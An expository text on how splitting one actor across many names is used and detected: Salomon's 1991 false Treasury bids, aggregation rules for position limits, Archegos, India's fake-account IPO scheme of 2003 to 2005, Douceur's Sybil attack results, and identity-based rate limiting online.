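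The reason the law holds is still disputed. The physicist Bonart argues that prices adjust to each participant's habits until that participant's trading no longer makes prices predictable. Bouchaud and colleagues consider this implausible because it would require identifying which trades in an anonymous market came from the same sender. They suspect a more mechanical cause, that the volumes bought and sold have to balance. If prices did depend on recognising the sender, splitting trades across names could change their effect on prices.

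### The same order from ten accounts

The cost of price impact grows faster than the quantity bought. If the market priced each account's purchases separately, a buyer who split 400,000 shares equally among ten accounts would pay about $8,400 in impact instead of $26,700.

Splitting an order across identities does not reduce its effect on the price. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied about 7.7 million metaorders by institutional investors in American shares between 2007 and 2010. When there were several metaorders in the same stock on the same day, their combined impact followed the square root of their net total, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. This fitted the data better than adding up a separate square-root impact for each metaorder. The price therefore reacts to how much investors buy on balance, however many of them there are.

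The fit explains only about 0.35 per cent of the variation in daily prices, since most price moves have nothing to do with these orders. The data also cover only about 5 per cent of trading and do not link orders that one investor placed through several brokers. The missing links matter less here than they might seem to, because a buyer who uses several brokers is doing the same thing as the buyer with ten accounts. The review *Order flow and price formation* (2021) attributes the result to anonymous trading, which prevents traders from telling metaorders apart.

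In the example, each of the ten accounts buys 0.4 per cent of the daily volume while the other nine together buy 3.6 per cent. Someone looking at one account alone would expect the price to rise by about 3 cents, but it rises by 10, as it would for a single buyer. Using several brokers may stop any one of them from learning the full size of the order, but the extra accounts do not reduce the order's total impact on the price.

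### Three bids for 35 per cent of an auction

The US Treasury borrows by auctioning notes and bonds. In 1991, bidders stated the yield, or annual return, they would accept, and the Treasury took the lowest yields first until it had sold the whole issue. Bids at the highest accepted yield usually exceeded the amount left to sell, so every bidder at that yield received the same percentage of the amount they bid for.

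Until July 1990, the Treasury accepted bids for more than 35 per cent of an issue, although no bidder could receive more than that. A large bid helped when bids were only partly filled. At a fill of 54 per cent, a bidder who wanted $3.15 billion of notes had to bid for $5.8 billion. Then Salomon Brothers, one of the largest dealers in government debt, bid for more than an entire issue of bonds from a government-backed corporation. The Treasury responded by recognising bids for no more than 35 per cent of an issue from one bidder at a single yield. The change led to a hostile relationship between the Treasury and Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government trading desk.

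On 21 February 1991, the Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, describes in *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992) how Salomon submitted three bids at a yield of 7.51 per cent, each for the maximum of $3.15 billion. One bid was in its own name. The other two were in the names of two customers, Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, without their knowledge or authorisation.

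| Bid in the name of | Amount bid | Share of the issue bid for | Received at a 54 per cent fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon | $3.15 billion | 35% | $1.701 billion |
| Quantum Fund | $3.15 billion | 35% | $1.701 billion |
| Mercury Asset Management | $3.15 billion | 35% | $1.701 billion |
| Total, all for Salomon | $9.45 billion | 105% | $5.103 billion, or 56.7% of the issue |

Salomon would have received between about $2.7 billion and $3.15 billion in notes if it had bid only in its own name, because removing the $6.3 billion of false bids would have raised the percentage filled for the remaining bids. The two borrowed names brought it roughly $2 billion or more in extra notes. The other bidders bore the loss, as the other creditors did when one creditor claimed under two names.

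To move the notes into its own account, Salomon needed records showing that the customers had bought them and sold them on. Mozer had a clerk write tickets "selling" $1.701 billion of notes to each customer at the auction price, and others selling them back to Salomon at the same price. Salomon's system would then have sent each customer a confirmation, so Mozer told the clerk to stop the confirmations.

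### How the scheme came to light

By chance, the dealer S.G. Warburg, which belonged to the same holding company as Mercury, had also bid for $100 million at 7.51 per cent in the same auction. If the two counted as one bidder, they had asked for more than 35 per cent. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed this within minutes, but nobody yet suspected that Mercury's bid was false. The Treasury accepted both bids for the time being, because the notes awarded to the two firms were within the limit, and looked into how closely the firms were related.

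On 17 April the Treasury wrote to Mercury that it would treat the two firms as one bidder in future, and sent Mozer a copy. Mozer told a senior director at Mercury that a clerk had entered its name by mistake and asked him to keep the matter confidential. On 24 April he admitted the Mercury bid to his superior, John Meriwether, but said he had never done anything else like it. The Quantum bid, which did not conflict with any other, went undiscovered until the summer.

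Salomon's chairman, president and chief legal officer heard about the Mercury bid within days. The chief legal officer said it appeared to be a crime and should be reported. Each executive assumed someone else would deal with Mozer, and the firm told the government nothing until 9 August. Meanwhile, on 25 April, Salomon bid $2.5 billion in another auction for a customer who had authorised only $1.5 billion.

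In the auction of $12.255 billion of two-year notes on 22 May, Salomon received $4.2 billion on its own bid and another $500 million by overstating a customer's order. It also held $485 million of the notes from trading before the auction. These should have counted towards its limit, but it left them off the bidding form. Together the three amounts came to 42.3 per cent of the issue.

Salomon and two customers received about 86 per cent of the notes at the auction. Further purchases brought Salomon and its customers to almost 94 per cent by settlement day, according to the Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve's *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992). This led to a *short squeeze*. Traders who had sold the notes in advance, expecting to buy them later, had to get them from the few owners. Those who borrowed notes had to lend cash in return, at interest rates one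 to two percentage points below usual.

Bids under false names account for only a small part of this concentration. Most of the notes went to customers who had authorised their bids and stayed within the 35 per cent limit. Three bidders who each stay within that limit can together hold a whole issue, and if they agree to keep the notes off the market, the effect is the same as if one of them had bought everything.

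Complaints about the squeeze led the Treasury to alert the SEC on 29 May, and Salomon hired a law firm to examine the May auction. The lawyers learned about the Mercury bid in July, reviewed a year of auctions and found more. In its later complaint, the SEC listed ten false bids in nine auctions between August 1989 and May 1991. They totalled $15.5 billion and brought Salomon $9.548 billion in securities.

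### The settlement and the new checks

Without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations, Salomon agreed in May 1992 to pay $290 million, made up of $190 million in penalties and forfeitures and $100 million for a fund to compensate people with civil claims. The total included about $27.8 million to settle an antitrust claim that Salomon and unnamed partners had agreed to restrict the supply of the May notes, according to the Department of Justice's *Judge Approves $27.8 Million Justice Department Antitrust* (1992). The chairman, the president and Meriwether had resigned in August 1991. The Treasury had barred Salomon from auctions, but within hours it allowed the firm to bid for itself again, though not for customers.

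The false bids had been easy to make because nobody in government checked with the customers whose names were used, and Salomon controlled the confirmations that would have revealed the scheme. The new rules therefore put the government in direct contact with customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began to phone some of them, and anyone who received more than $500 million through a dealer had to confirm the bid in writing by ten o'clock on the next business day. If the dealer had also won more than 25 per cent of the auction for itself, officials would call the customer as well. If a customer did not confirm, the dealer had to take the notes itself. If that would break the 35 per cent limit, the Treasury would instead reduce the size of the issue.

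These checks would have covered both false bids of February 1991, each of which received $1.701 billion, and the overstated order in May. But if a customer had agreed to lend its name, it would confirm the bid and the checks would fail. The Treasury had found a version of this in *noncompetitive* bids, which let small investors buy at the average yield without specifying one. Dealers arranged for lists of people, often their own employees, to each bid for the maximum and sell the notes to the firm shortly after the auction. These were real people, unlike the fabricated account holders in India's share offerings a decade later. The Treasury began to look more closely at people who regularly placed large noncompetitive bids, and it banned noncompetitive bids by anyone who already had a position in the notes.

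The 35 per cent limit still applies. The current auction rules generally count a company and its majority-owned affiliates as one bidder, so the question about Warburg and Mercury now has a written answer. Affiliates that make their bidding decisions independently can ask the Treasury to recognise them as separate bidders.

### Limits that add up accounts

Regulators of futures, shares and options have gone further and written rules for deciding which accounts belong together. The table compares three American rules.

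| Rule | Threshold | Accounts that count together | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures position limits, 17 CFR 150.4 | Varies by commodity, for example 1,200 corn contracts close to delivery | Accounts that a person controls or owns at least 10% of, and those of people acting together | The position is illegal unless an exemption applies |
| SEC large trader rule, 13h-1 | 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | Accounts over which a person or the firms it controls have investment discretion | The trader must register and use an identifying number |
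| Options exchanges' professional customer test | More than 390 orders a day on average over a calendar month | All accounts that a person beneficially owns | The customer loses priority and usually pays higher fees |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets the futures limits, which are meant to stop a speculator from cornering a market. The limits apply to positions however long the trader took to build them, whereas a bank adds up a customer's cash transactions only within one business day. Rule 150.4 usually attributes an entire account to each person who owns at least 10 per cent of it. If a company holds 800 corn contracts and owns 10 per cent of a trading firm with 500, its total is 1,300, which exceeds the limit of 1,200, although its share of the firm's position is only 50 contracts.

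Position limits also apply to the combined holdings of people who act together, even when each person owns their own account. In 1977, members of the Hunt family of Texas and a family company each kept within a limit of 3 million bushels of soybean futures but together held more than 20 million. The CFTC sued, and in 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that they had acted together and broken the limit.

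Strict aggregation would be difficult for a large bank or fund company, whose divisions may trade without knowing about each other. The rule lets a firm leave an affiliate's positions out of its total if the two make trading decisions independently. They must develop their trading systems separately, have written procedures that prevent each from learning of the other's trades, and share neither the employees who control trading nor risk systems that reveal positions. Similar exemptions cover many passive investors in commodity funds and independent managers who trade for a client. A firm that hedges a real commercial risk, such as a grain merchant with corn in storage, can exceed the limit itself.

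An investor could exploit these exemptions by putting money into several funds that all follow the same strategy. Rule 150.4 therefore requires anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts with substantially identical strategies to add those positions together. In 2017, CFTC staff said they would enforce this requirement only against people who deliberately used such accounts to get around the limits.

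The SEC's large trader rule assigns one identification number to a trader with many accounts and brokers so that the SEC can link the trades afterwards, but it does not limit trading. The SEC proposed such a rule in August 1991, with a threshold of 100,000 shares or $4 million in 24 hours, but adopted it only in 2011, with the much higher thresholds in the table. Purchases and sales both count toward the threshold, so someone who buys 1 million shares and sells them the same day reaches 2 million. The count excludes gifts, certain transactions in company mergers and some others that provide little information about market activity.

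Large traders must give their number to every broker they use, and brokers must keep records of the trades, which the SEC can request. The rule forbids traders from splitting accounts to stay below the threshold. Brokers must also watch for customers who should have registered, but each broker sees only the trades a customer makes through it.

The options test limits who gets the advantages meant for ordinary customers. Exchanges usually charge these customers less than professional dealers and fill the customers' orders first when prices are equal. Some customers with fast computers began trading like dealers while keeping these advantages. The exchanges therefore classify customers who average more than 390 orders a day, one for each minute of the trading day, as professionals. Orders are added across accounts, so a customer who places 250 a day from each of two accounts averages 500 and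 counts as a professional.

When counting a customer's orders, the exchanges had to distinguish splitting an order from splitting an identity. If a customer buys 5,000 contracts of one option and the broker's software sends the order in 50 pieces, the exchange generally counts one order. A combined order with up to eight parts, such as buying one option and selling another, also counts as one. Brokers review their customers' order counts at least every quarter, but a customer who divides orders between two brokers may escape notice because neither broker sees the total.

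### Archegos and its banks

The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 shows how large a position can become when no one adds up its parts. Archegos managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, and bet on a handful of stocks, mainly through *total return swaps*. In these contracts, a bank pays its client any gain on a stock, and the client pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The bank usually buys the stock to cover itself, so the bank, not the client, appears as the owner.

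American law requires anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a company's shares to disclose the stake, but cash-settled swaps generally did not count. The large trader rule covers trades in listed shares and options, so it did not cover the swaps either. Archegos had these swaps with several banks, including Credit Suisse, Nomura, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Each bank could limit its own exposure, but none could see what the others had lent.

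At its peak, Archegos had about $36 billion of its own money and positions of about $160 billion. When some of the shares fell and it could not pay what it owed, the banks sold the shares they held as hedges, which pushed prices down further. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

Archegos could lawfully hold swaps with several banks under its own name. But it lied to the banks about its other positions, and in 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. Even an honest client could have built up large positions without any one bank knowing the total. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring holders of large swap positions to disclose them publicly, but it later dropped the plan.

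### Halting the market whoever is trading

American exchanges also have a limit that applies to the whole market rather than to individual accounts. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7 per cent below its previous close, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent triggers another 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3.25 pm. These halts occurred four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A separate system pauses trading in a single stock when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes.

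Under these rules, a seller gains nothing by using ten accounts, because the exchange looks only at the price, which responds to the total sold. The exchange therefore does not need to know who owns each account. A halt gives buyers time to arrive and lenders time to ask for more collateral, and it interrupts a fall in which each sale forces another.

A market-wide halt also stops people with good reason to sell. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which can bring it on sooner. Price limits also don't control who holds the shares or prevent dangerously large positions. On 26 March 2021, as banks sold off Archegos's positions, shares in the media company ViacomCBS fell by more than a quarter while the S&P 500 rose, so the market-wide halt was not triggered. Such a halt would not have helped with the Treasury notes of May 1991 either, since a squeeze can last for weeks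 without a crash.

The Treasury adopted a remedy for squeezes that also works without identifying the traders. In 1992 it announced that it would sell more of a security when an acute shortage persisted, whatever the cause. A trader who has bought 94 per cent of an issue then loses control of the supply, however many names the purchases are in. The Treasury, the SEC and the New York Fed also wanted backup authority to demand reports from holders of large positions, while the Federal Reserve Board thought the new sales made such reports unnecessary. Congress granted the authority in 1993. When a shortage of ten-year notes followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury sold more of them at an unscheduled auction that October. The drawback is that extra supply lowers the price for every holder, including those who had no part in the shortage.

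## Thousands of accounts in India's share offerings, 2003 to 2005

Indian rules reserve part of a public share offering for small investors. Between 2003 and 2005, a few dozen operators and their backers obtained many of these shares by applying under tens of thousands of names. The operators mostly invented the names, unlike Salomon, which had put real customers' names on its false bids.

### The reserved quota

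When a company first sells shares to the public, in an *initial public offering*, investors often apply for more shares than it is selling. In India then, applicants paid in advance, received a fraction of the shares they had asked for and were refunded the rest of their money. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, defined small investors only by the size of their applications, which it limited to 50,000 rupees and later to 100,000. A dollar was worth about 44 rupees in 2005. According to SEBI's *In the matter of investigation into initial Public Offerings* (2006), the small investors' part of a popular offering was typically much less oversubscribed than the rest.

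According to SEBI's *Order In the matter of Yes Bank Ltd* (2005), Yes Bank offered 70 million shares at 45 rupees each in June 2005, with half reserved for institutions, a quarter for small investors and a quarter for other large applicants. Small investors applied for 9.96 times the number of shares reserved for them, and the other large applicants for 43.68 times the number reserved for them.

Roopalben Panchal of Ahmedabad, the best-known of the operators, collected 947,250 of these shares. The table shows what she would have needed to get them in each part, assuming applicants received shares in proportion to what they asked for.

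| | One large application | Many small applications |
|---|---|---|
| Shares to apply for | 41.4 million | 9.4 million |
| Money to pay in advance | 1,862 million rupees | 425 million rupees |
| Names needed | 1 | About 9,000 |

The small applications needed less than a quarter of the money, but the quota effectively capped each name at 150 shares. An application for 1,050 shares cost 47,250 rupees, just under the ceiling, and could win at most 150.

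Panchal's associates sold most of the shares for an average of 61.40 rupees, so an account that received 150 shares made a profit of 2,460 rupees. Not every application succeeded, so the average profit per application was about 1,730 rupees. Borrowing 47,250 rupees for three weeks at, say, 10 per cent a year would have cost about 270. That left almost 1,500 rupees to pay for setting up the identity, which the operator could reuse in the next offering.

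The companies received the same price for their shares whoever bought them, so the loss fell on genuine small investors, who received fewer shares or none. SEBI did not accuse the companies or their founders, according to Agrawal, a lawyer who investigated some of the cases while at SEBI.

### Fifteen thousand people with one bank account

Indian investors hold their shares electronically at one of two central depositories, NSDL and CDSL. They open accounts there through a broker or bank, which must check who they are. An investor needs such an account to apply for shares.

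SEBI's *In the matter of IPO irregularities* (2011), an order against Panchal and five relatives, describes how the family created applicants. They listed 1,000 first names and gave each the surname Zala. They then reused the list with the surname Rathod, then with others, until they had 15 lists totaling 15,000 names.

A relative had a real account, number 9550, at Bharat Overseas Bank. The family produced letters in which the bank appeared to vouch for each invented person, with account numbers running from 9550/1 to 9550/15000. A bank letter counted as proof of both identity and address. The family used these letters to open 15,000 share accounts on 15 and 16 July 2005, so the cost of the one real bank account was close to nothing per name.

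The family also needed money for the applications. It opened 39 bank accounts, each held jointly with 50 invented people, which allowed it to borrow from banks in their names. Private financiers provided more. The family applied from thousands of share accounts at once and moved the shares allotted to them into its own accounts before trading began. Over 18 offerings, it passed about 45 per cent of the shares to the financiers, and the rest stayed with relatives or went to others. The financiers usually sold on the first day of trading.

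Roopalben Panchal had guarded against applicants keeping the shares allotted in their names. Her brother-in-law, Dipak Panchal, told SEBI that she had collected signed transfer instructions from all the applicants when they applied. He described them as friends, relatives and associates, and said that eight backers had supplied the money, which Roopalben passed on to the applicants.

### Adding up the IDFC shares

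The 15,000 accounts were ready just as the infrastructure lender IDFC opened its offering on 15 July. The Securities Appellate Tribunal's *In the matter of Karvy Stock Broking Ltd* (2007) recounts SEBI's finding that Panchal's account at CDSL received 266 shares from each of 14,790 accounts on 8 August, four days before trading began. It gives a total of 3,943,184 shares from 14,807 accounts.

These figures do not match, since 14,790 × 266 is only 3,934,140. The missing 9,044 shares equal 17 × 532, so the other 17 accounts probably sent 532 shares each, twice the usual amount. Panchal's account at NSDL followed this pattern, receiving 266 shares from each of 12,253 accounts and 532 from each of four, according to Rediff's *Sebi unearths another scam in IDFC IPO* (2006).

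| Panchal's account at | Accounts sending 266 shares | Accounts sending 532 shares | Total shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDSL | 14,790 | 17 (inferred) | 3,943,184 |
| NSDL | 12,253 | 4 | 3,261,426 |
| Both | 27,043 | 21 | 7,204,610 |

SEBI's 2011 order puts the family's total slightly higher, at 7,300,104 shares. The family and its backers gained about 258 million rupees from IDFC, more than half of the 451 million they made from 18 offerings.

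### How the pooled shares gave the scheme away

The applicants looked much like ordinary small investors until the shares were transferred. The stock exchanges did not look at individual application forms. The registrar, the firm that processes applications and allots the shares, said it had rejected 487 Yes Bank applications and 1,526 IDFC applications as duplicates, but thousands of invented names got past it.

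After complaints about abuse of share offerings, SEBI asked the exchanges to look at transfers made before trading began. The Bombay exchange noticed that Panchal had transferred 931,600 Yes Bank shares on 11 July 2005, the day before trading began, although she was not among the 100 largest recipients in the offering. She had applied for 1,050 shares in her own name and could have received at most 150.

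SEBI then traced the shares back to the accounts that had sent them. NSDL's records showed that 6,315 accounts had each sent her 150 shares, and 6,221 of those accounts listed her sister's address. In the IDFC offering, all 14,807 accounts at CDSL shared three addresses. Each account was within the rules on its own, but the transfers showed which ones belonged together.

SEBI turned this into a general test by searching the depositories' records from 2003 to 2005 for accounts that had received shares privately from 500 or more other accounts. It found 24 operators, 82 financiers and 58,938 accounts used in 21 offerings. The test would have missed an operator who spread the shares over several collecting accounts, each with fewer than 500 senders, so the true totals may be higher.

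The operators could have avoided these transfers by selling directly from each small account once trading began, but they would have had to place thousands of separate sales and then collect the money, which would also have left a trail. The financiers also wanted the shares as soon as possible, probably because they had lent against them.

The paperwork provided further evidence. One woman's signatures on several forms did not match the one on her tax card, and Agrawal writes that some accounts used photographs from a matrimonial website. Any of the firms handling the forms could have found such signs earlier.

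### The firms that opened the accounts

One broker, Karvy Stock Broking, had opened 49,708 of the 58,938 accounts, or 84 per cent, and had opened more than 10,000 on a single day. Karvy relied on outside agents, whom it called business associates, to bring in customers and check their documents. In a criminal complaint it later filed against four of them, Karvy said it either gave associates special rates or paid them for each account. *Sebi vs Karvy Stock Broking Ltd* (2007), SEBI's order against the Karvy companies, quotes this complaint.

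One of the four accused was Dipak Panchal's firm, so Karvy had relied on the Panchals to confirm that the people they had invented were real, and had rewarded them for each one. Karvy also had reasons not to look closely, since it collected charges on every account and the group's other companies lent money for applications, acted as registrar and sold the shares. A ticket seller has a similar conflict of interest if it earns fees from buyers who break its limits.

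Karvy said that its associates had deceived it. It argued that the bank letters looked genuine and that it had no system for comparing photographs across thousands of forms. It had more than 18,000 associates, and other firms had also opened accounts with shared addresses. But Roopalben Panchal claimed that Karvy had approached her with a paper explaining how to legally obtain more shares than usual, DNA reported.

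SEBI's inquiry officer found that Karvy had actively helped the operators but could not conclude from circumstantial evidence that it had forged the letters. According to Business Standard, SEBI held in 2014 that Karvy had "turned a blind eye" to names that recurred with "mathematical regularity". Neither Karvy nor its agents lost money by accepting an invented customer, whether Karvy colluded or was careless.

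The depositories were supposed to supervise the firms. SEBI found that NSDL's inspections covered less than 1 per cent of accounts, and usually less than 0.1 per cent. About half of the new accounts checked had errors, yet NSDL fined firms only a few hundred rupees and waived the fines if they corrected the mistakes. The committee that could have disciplined the firms had never met. NSDL's software accepted any data that came from a registered firm.

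Both depositories had also added a field for a correspondence address, although SEBI had refused NSDL's request to add one. Operators and financiers could enter their own address there and receive the letters and refunds meant for thousands of applicants.

### Penalties and ten years of litigation

SEBI estimated the gains from all 21 offerings at 1,188 million rupees, about $26 million, by multiplying the shares each account received by the difference between the offer price and the first day's closing price. The figure is notional because some operators sold later or at other prices.

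In April 2006 SEBI barred the 24 operators and 82 financiers from the securities market until further notice. In November it ordered the two depositories and eight account-opening firms to pay a total of 1,158 million rupees, with the depositories paying half. SEBI held that these firms had made the scheme possible and could recover the money from the operators. The order was interim, and any firm cleared by later inquiries would owe nothing.

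SEBI issued its order against the Panchals in 2011, after the family had missed or postponed most of its hearings. It barred all six from the market and ordered them to pay 360.9 million rupees, according to DNA.

The case against Karvy lasted longer. In June 2007 SEBI suspended its broking licence for three months and stopped it from opening share accounts until the end of the year. A year later the appeal tribunal sent the case back and told SEBI to decide separately on each of Karvy's roles. SEBI's *Order in the matter of irregularities in IPOs* summarises the 2014 decision on account opening, which barred Karvy from taking new clients for 18 months. Karvy had already been barred for slightly longer under interim orders, so the decision had no further effect.

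SEBI also barred Karvy from taking new broking clients for six months, but the tribunal overturned that bar in January 2015. SEBI's *In the matter of irregularities in the Initial Public Offerings* (2015) replaced it with a one-year bar on new work in share offerings. Karvy had told SEBI that more than 100,000 customers had left and that it had lost about 5 billion rupees in broking revenue over ten years. Karvy was asking for leniency, so its estimate may be high.

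A smaller case settled how SEBI could prove common control. Opee Stock-Link collected 12,053 Jet Airways shares from 553 accounts. The tribunal accepted that the account holders were real investors who had applied with their own money and then sold their shares privately, and that no rule forbade this. In 2016 the Supreme Court disagreed and inferred from the pattern of activity that the holders were invented or had lent their names. Many of the accounts had the same address, and all 553 holders had sold at the same price, some before the shares had a market price. Most closed their accounts once SEBI began asking questions.

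### What the rules now count

In 2007 SEBI made the tax number compulsory for all securities transactions, and the quota now applies to each tax number. Each person may have only one, and registrars can now reject a second application with the same number even if the name and address differ. Application money also stays frozen in a bank account until the company allots the shares, so there are no longer refunds to thousands of people for an operator to collect.

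SEBI raised the ceiling for small applications to 200,000 rupees in 2010 and changed the method of allotment in 2012. Each small applicant now receives one minimum lot before anyone receives more. If there are fewer lots than applicants, a draw decides who gets one. Someone who can afford only one lot then has the same chance as someone who applies for the maximum.

But the new method makes extra names more valuable in a heavily oversubscribed offering, because a larger application no longer wins more shares. A family of five adults can lawfully make five applications with their own money. An operator who pays five strangers to apply and hand over the shares passes the same check, because all five tax numbers are real. SEBI would again have to trace the money or shares to find the connection.

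## Sybil attacks on online services

India can hold each investor to one small application because the state issues one tax number per person. Most online services have no such number to check. They know their users only by the messages they receive, and one computer can send messages under any number of names. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research worked out how much a system can learn about its participants from messages alone. He had in mind peer-to-peer systems, in which participants' computers share tasks such as storing backup files. These systems keep copies of each file on several computers so that no single dishonest participant can destroy it. The copies give no protection if one computer using several names holds them all.

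### Douceur's model

In Douceur's model, an *entity* is a real participant, such as a computer. An *identity* is a lasting name that an entity presents to others, such as a cryptographic key it generated itself. A correct entity follows the rules and presents one identity, while a faulty one does whatever its resources allow and may present many. Entities know each other only through messages broadcast over a shared network. Douceur excludes direct cables between them because a cable would show that a separate machine is at the other end.

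The model assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every message arrives within a fixed time, and nobody can jam the network or break the encryption. An attack that succeeds under these conditions will also succeed on a real network.

Without an authority to vouch for identities, an entity can test each identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur proved two results about each method.

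### Testing identities directly

Two identities can show that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. A tester can therefore require each identity to use a resource, such as computing power. It sends each identity a random number and a puzzle to solve within a time limit. The identity must find characters to add to the number so that a scrambling function, called a hash, turns the whole string into a value that ends in a required number of binary zeros. These characters can be found only by trial and error, which takes about a million tries on average for twenty zeros, but the tester can check the answer with a single calculation.

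The first result is that an entity with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant can present *ρ* identities. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, so a computer 50 times as fast can pass it 50 times. In a system with 99 ordinary computers and one of these fast ones, the fast one can hold 50 of the 149 identities, just over a third. Nearly all protocols that let computers agree despite dishonest participants assume that at least two-thirds are honest, so one participant in a hundred is enough to defeat them.

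The second result is that if an entity does not test all identities at the same moment, even the weakest computer can present an unlimited number. If each test is a puzzle that takes this computer one minute, it can solve them one after another and register 1,440 identities a day. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can ask each identity to hold a large block of data and repeatedly request excerpts from it, which ties up the space for as long as the identity exists. But the test also takes up most of an honest participant's disk.

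### Relying on others to vouch

The third result covers an entity that accepts any identity vouched for by *q* accepted identities. In that case, *q* faulty entities can introduce as many invented identities as they like, and so can a smaller group with enough resources. If *q* is 10, a single machine with eleven times the minimum resources can pass the direct test under ten names, which can then vouch for all the others.

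The fourth result applies even to a faulty entity with the minimum resources. If the honest entities test newcomers at different times, such an entity can present a number of identities roughly equal to the number of honest entities divided by *q*, the number of vouchers each identity needs. With 1,000 honest entities and *q* at 10, it passes the tests of the first ten under one name, those of the next ten under another, and so on, until it has 100 names with ten honest vouchers each. A system that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty can then tolerate only one faulty entity in 300.

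Honest entities can prevent this by testing newcomers at the same time, if an honest newcomer can answer all the tests at once. Douceur shows that a newcomer can do this with puzzles, because one computation can solve the combined puzzles of many testers. This is probably impossible with storage tests, because space that holds one tester's data cannot hold another's.

Douceur concludes that, without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless a system meets three conditions:

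- All entities have nearly identical resources.
- All entities test all identities at the same time, across the whole system.
- Where entities accept vouching, they require more vouchers than there are faulty entities in the system.

The four results are theorems about the model. Douceur's claim that no large system can meet the conditions is a judgement about practice, and a safe one, since the internet connects devices as unequal as phones and data centres. Even so, resource tests can make each identity expensive, which may be enough where an operator wants splitting to cost more than it brings in.

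Some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a system that identifies each computer by its internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change at such an organisation could remove the system's protection against Sybil attacks. His example was a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, the newer address system, which would eliminate much of the central allocation of addresses.

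### Limits per address, per key and per account

Online services use *rate limits*, which cap the number of requests in a given period, to protect their servers and share capacity. A service is the authority that issues its accounts, but it usually does not know which accounts belong to the same person. For visitors who have not logged in, it often has little to count except internet addresses.

One person can use many addresses. A phone and a home computer usually have different ones, and criminals control *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers, with thousands. These addresses may have nothing in common that an operator could filter on. In *Cats vs Mice* (2025), a discussion on the mailing list of the North American network operators' group NANOG, an operator described a *crawler*, a program that copies web pages, that had sent requests from at least tens of thousands of addresses. Each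 address made only one request, so even a limit of one request per address would have stopped none of them. The operator put 99 per cent of the site behind a login, which let the site count requests by account but forced casual readers to register.

Many people can also share one address. The older system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers use *carrier-grade network address translation* to put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. The customers do not choose this and usually do not know. If a website allows 100 requests an hour from each address, a thousand households sharing one address can make only one request each every ten hours, while one principal with a thousand addresses can make 100,000 an hour.

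In *One IP address, many users* (2025), Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, trained a program to recognise shared addresses. They used more than 200,000 addresses that internet providers appeared to share among customers, 180,000 belonging to services that disguise a user's address, and almost 900,000 with a single subscriber. The program sorted 98 per cent of the test addresses correctly, although some of the labels came from network records that may be out of date. The websites that Cloudflare protects applied rate limits to provider-shared addresses three times as often as to others, even though automated traffic made up a similar median share (4.8 per cent against 4.7) and a lower mean share (7 per cent against 13.1). The burden falls most heavily on poorer countries, which came late to the internet and received few addresses.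 African networks had the most users per address.

Programs usually identify themselves with an *access key*, a secret string that the service issues. A customer may reasonably want a separate key for each program or employee, but if every key has its own allowance, the customer can double its total allowance by requesting a second key. The service can prevent this from its own records by adding up the usage of all keys on an account. Conversely, if a company builds one key into an app with thousands of users, a few heavy users can exhaust the allowance for everyone.

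When one person opens several accounts, the service has no record linking them. Levine, Shields and Margolin note in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that people also share accounts, for instance to avoid paying twice for the same music.

### Counting wrong passwords by target

If a service blocks each address after ten wrong passwords, someone with 1,000 addresses can still try 10,000 passwords on one person's account. A post on the mailing list of InCommon (2013), a login network for American universities, describes this kind of limit, which counts an address's failures across all accounts. A service can sometimes avoid the problem by counting something the attacker cannot multiply, such as failures on the targeted account.

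Services can instead count failed logins against the account under attack, whatever address they come from. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US government's standards agency, allow at most 100 consecutive failures with one password or device on one account. After that, the service must disable the password or device until the owner has set it up again. One hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, however many addresses the attacker uses. ARIN (2021), which allocates internet addresses in North America, has adopted a limit of this kind. CIRCL's *CWE 307*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists locking the targeted account among the common protections.

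The attacker can add addresses but cannot create more copies of the victim's account. However, a per-account limit on failed logins lets anyone lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. To make this less likely, NIST advises services to disregard earlier failures once the owner has logged in successfully. An attacker who makes only a few guesses on each of many accounts will also stay below every account's limit, so a service still has to watch failures by address and in total. The limit only helps when an attack targets accounts, so it would not have helped against the crawler, which put a load on the whole site.

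### Certificates and documents

When a service has to count people, the most direct defence is an authority that gives each person exactly one certificate. Levine and colleagues sorted 90 papers that mentioned the problem and found that about half either proposed certification or offered no solution. They note that Douceur gave no method for ensuring one certificate per person. In practice, someone has to check each person, and the authority has to find and cancel lost and stolen certificates. The Indian depositories relied on brokers for this work, and the brokers accepted 15,000 invented people with letters from one bank.

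A worldwide service also needs an authority that everyone trusts, and demands for identity documents drive honest users away. Asking for documents would defeat the purpose of some services. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, whose members need to keep their condition from people they know.

A service can limit each physical device to one account. This assumes that devices are expensive, and it fails against someone who can afford several. In mobile networks, shared movement can also suggest that several identities are on one phone, but a person with two phones can avoid this by keeping them apart.

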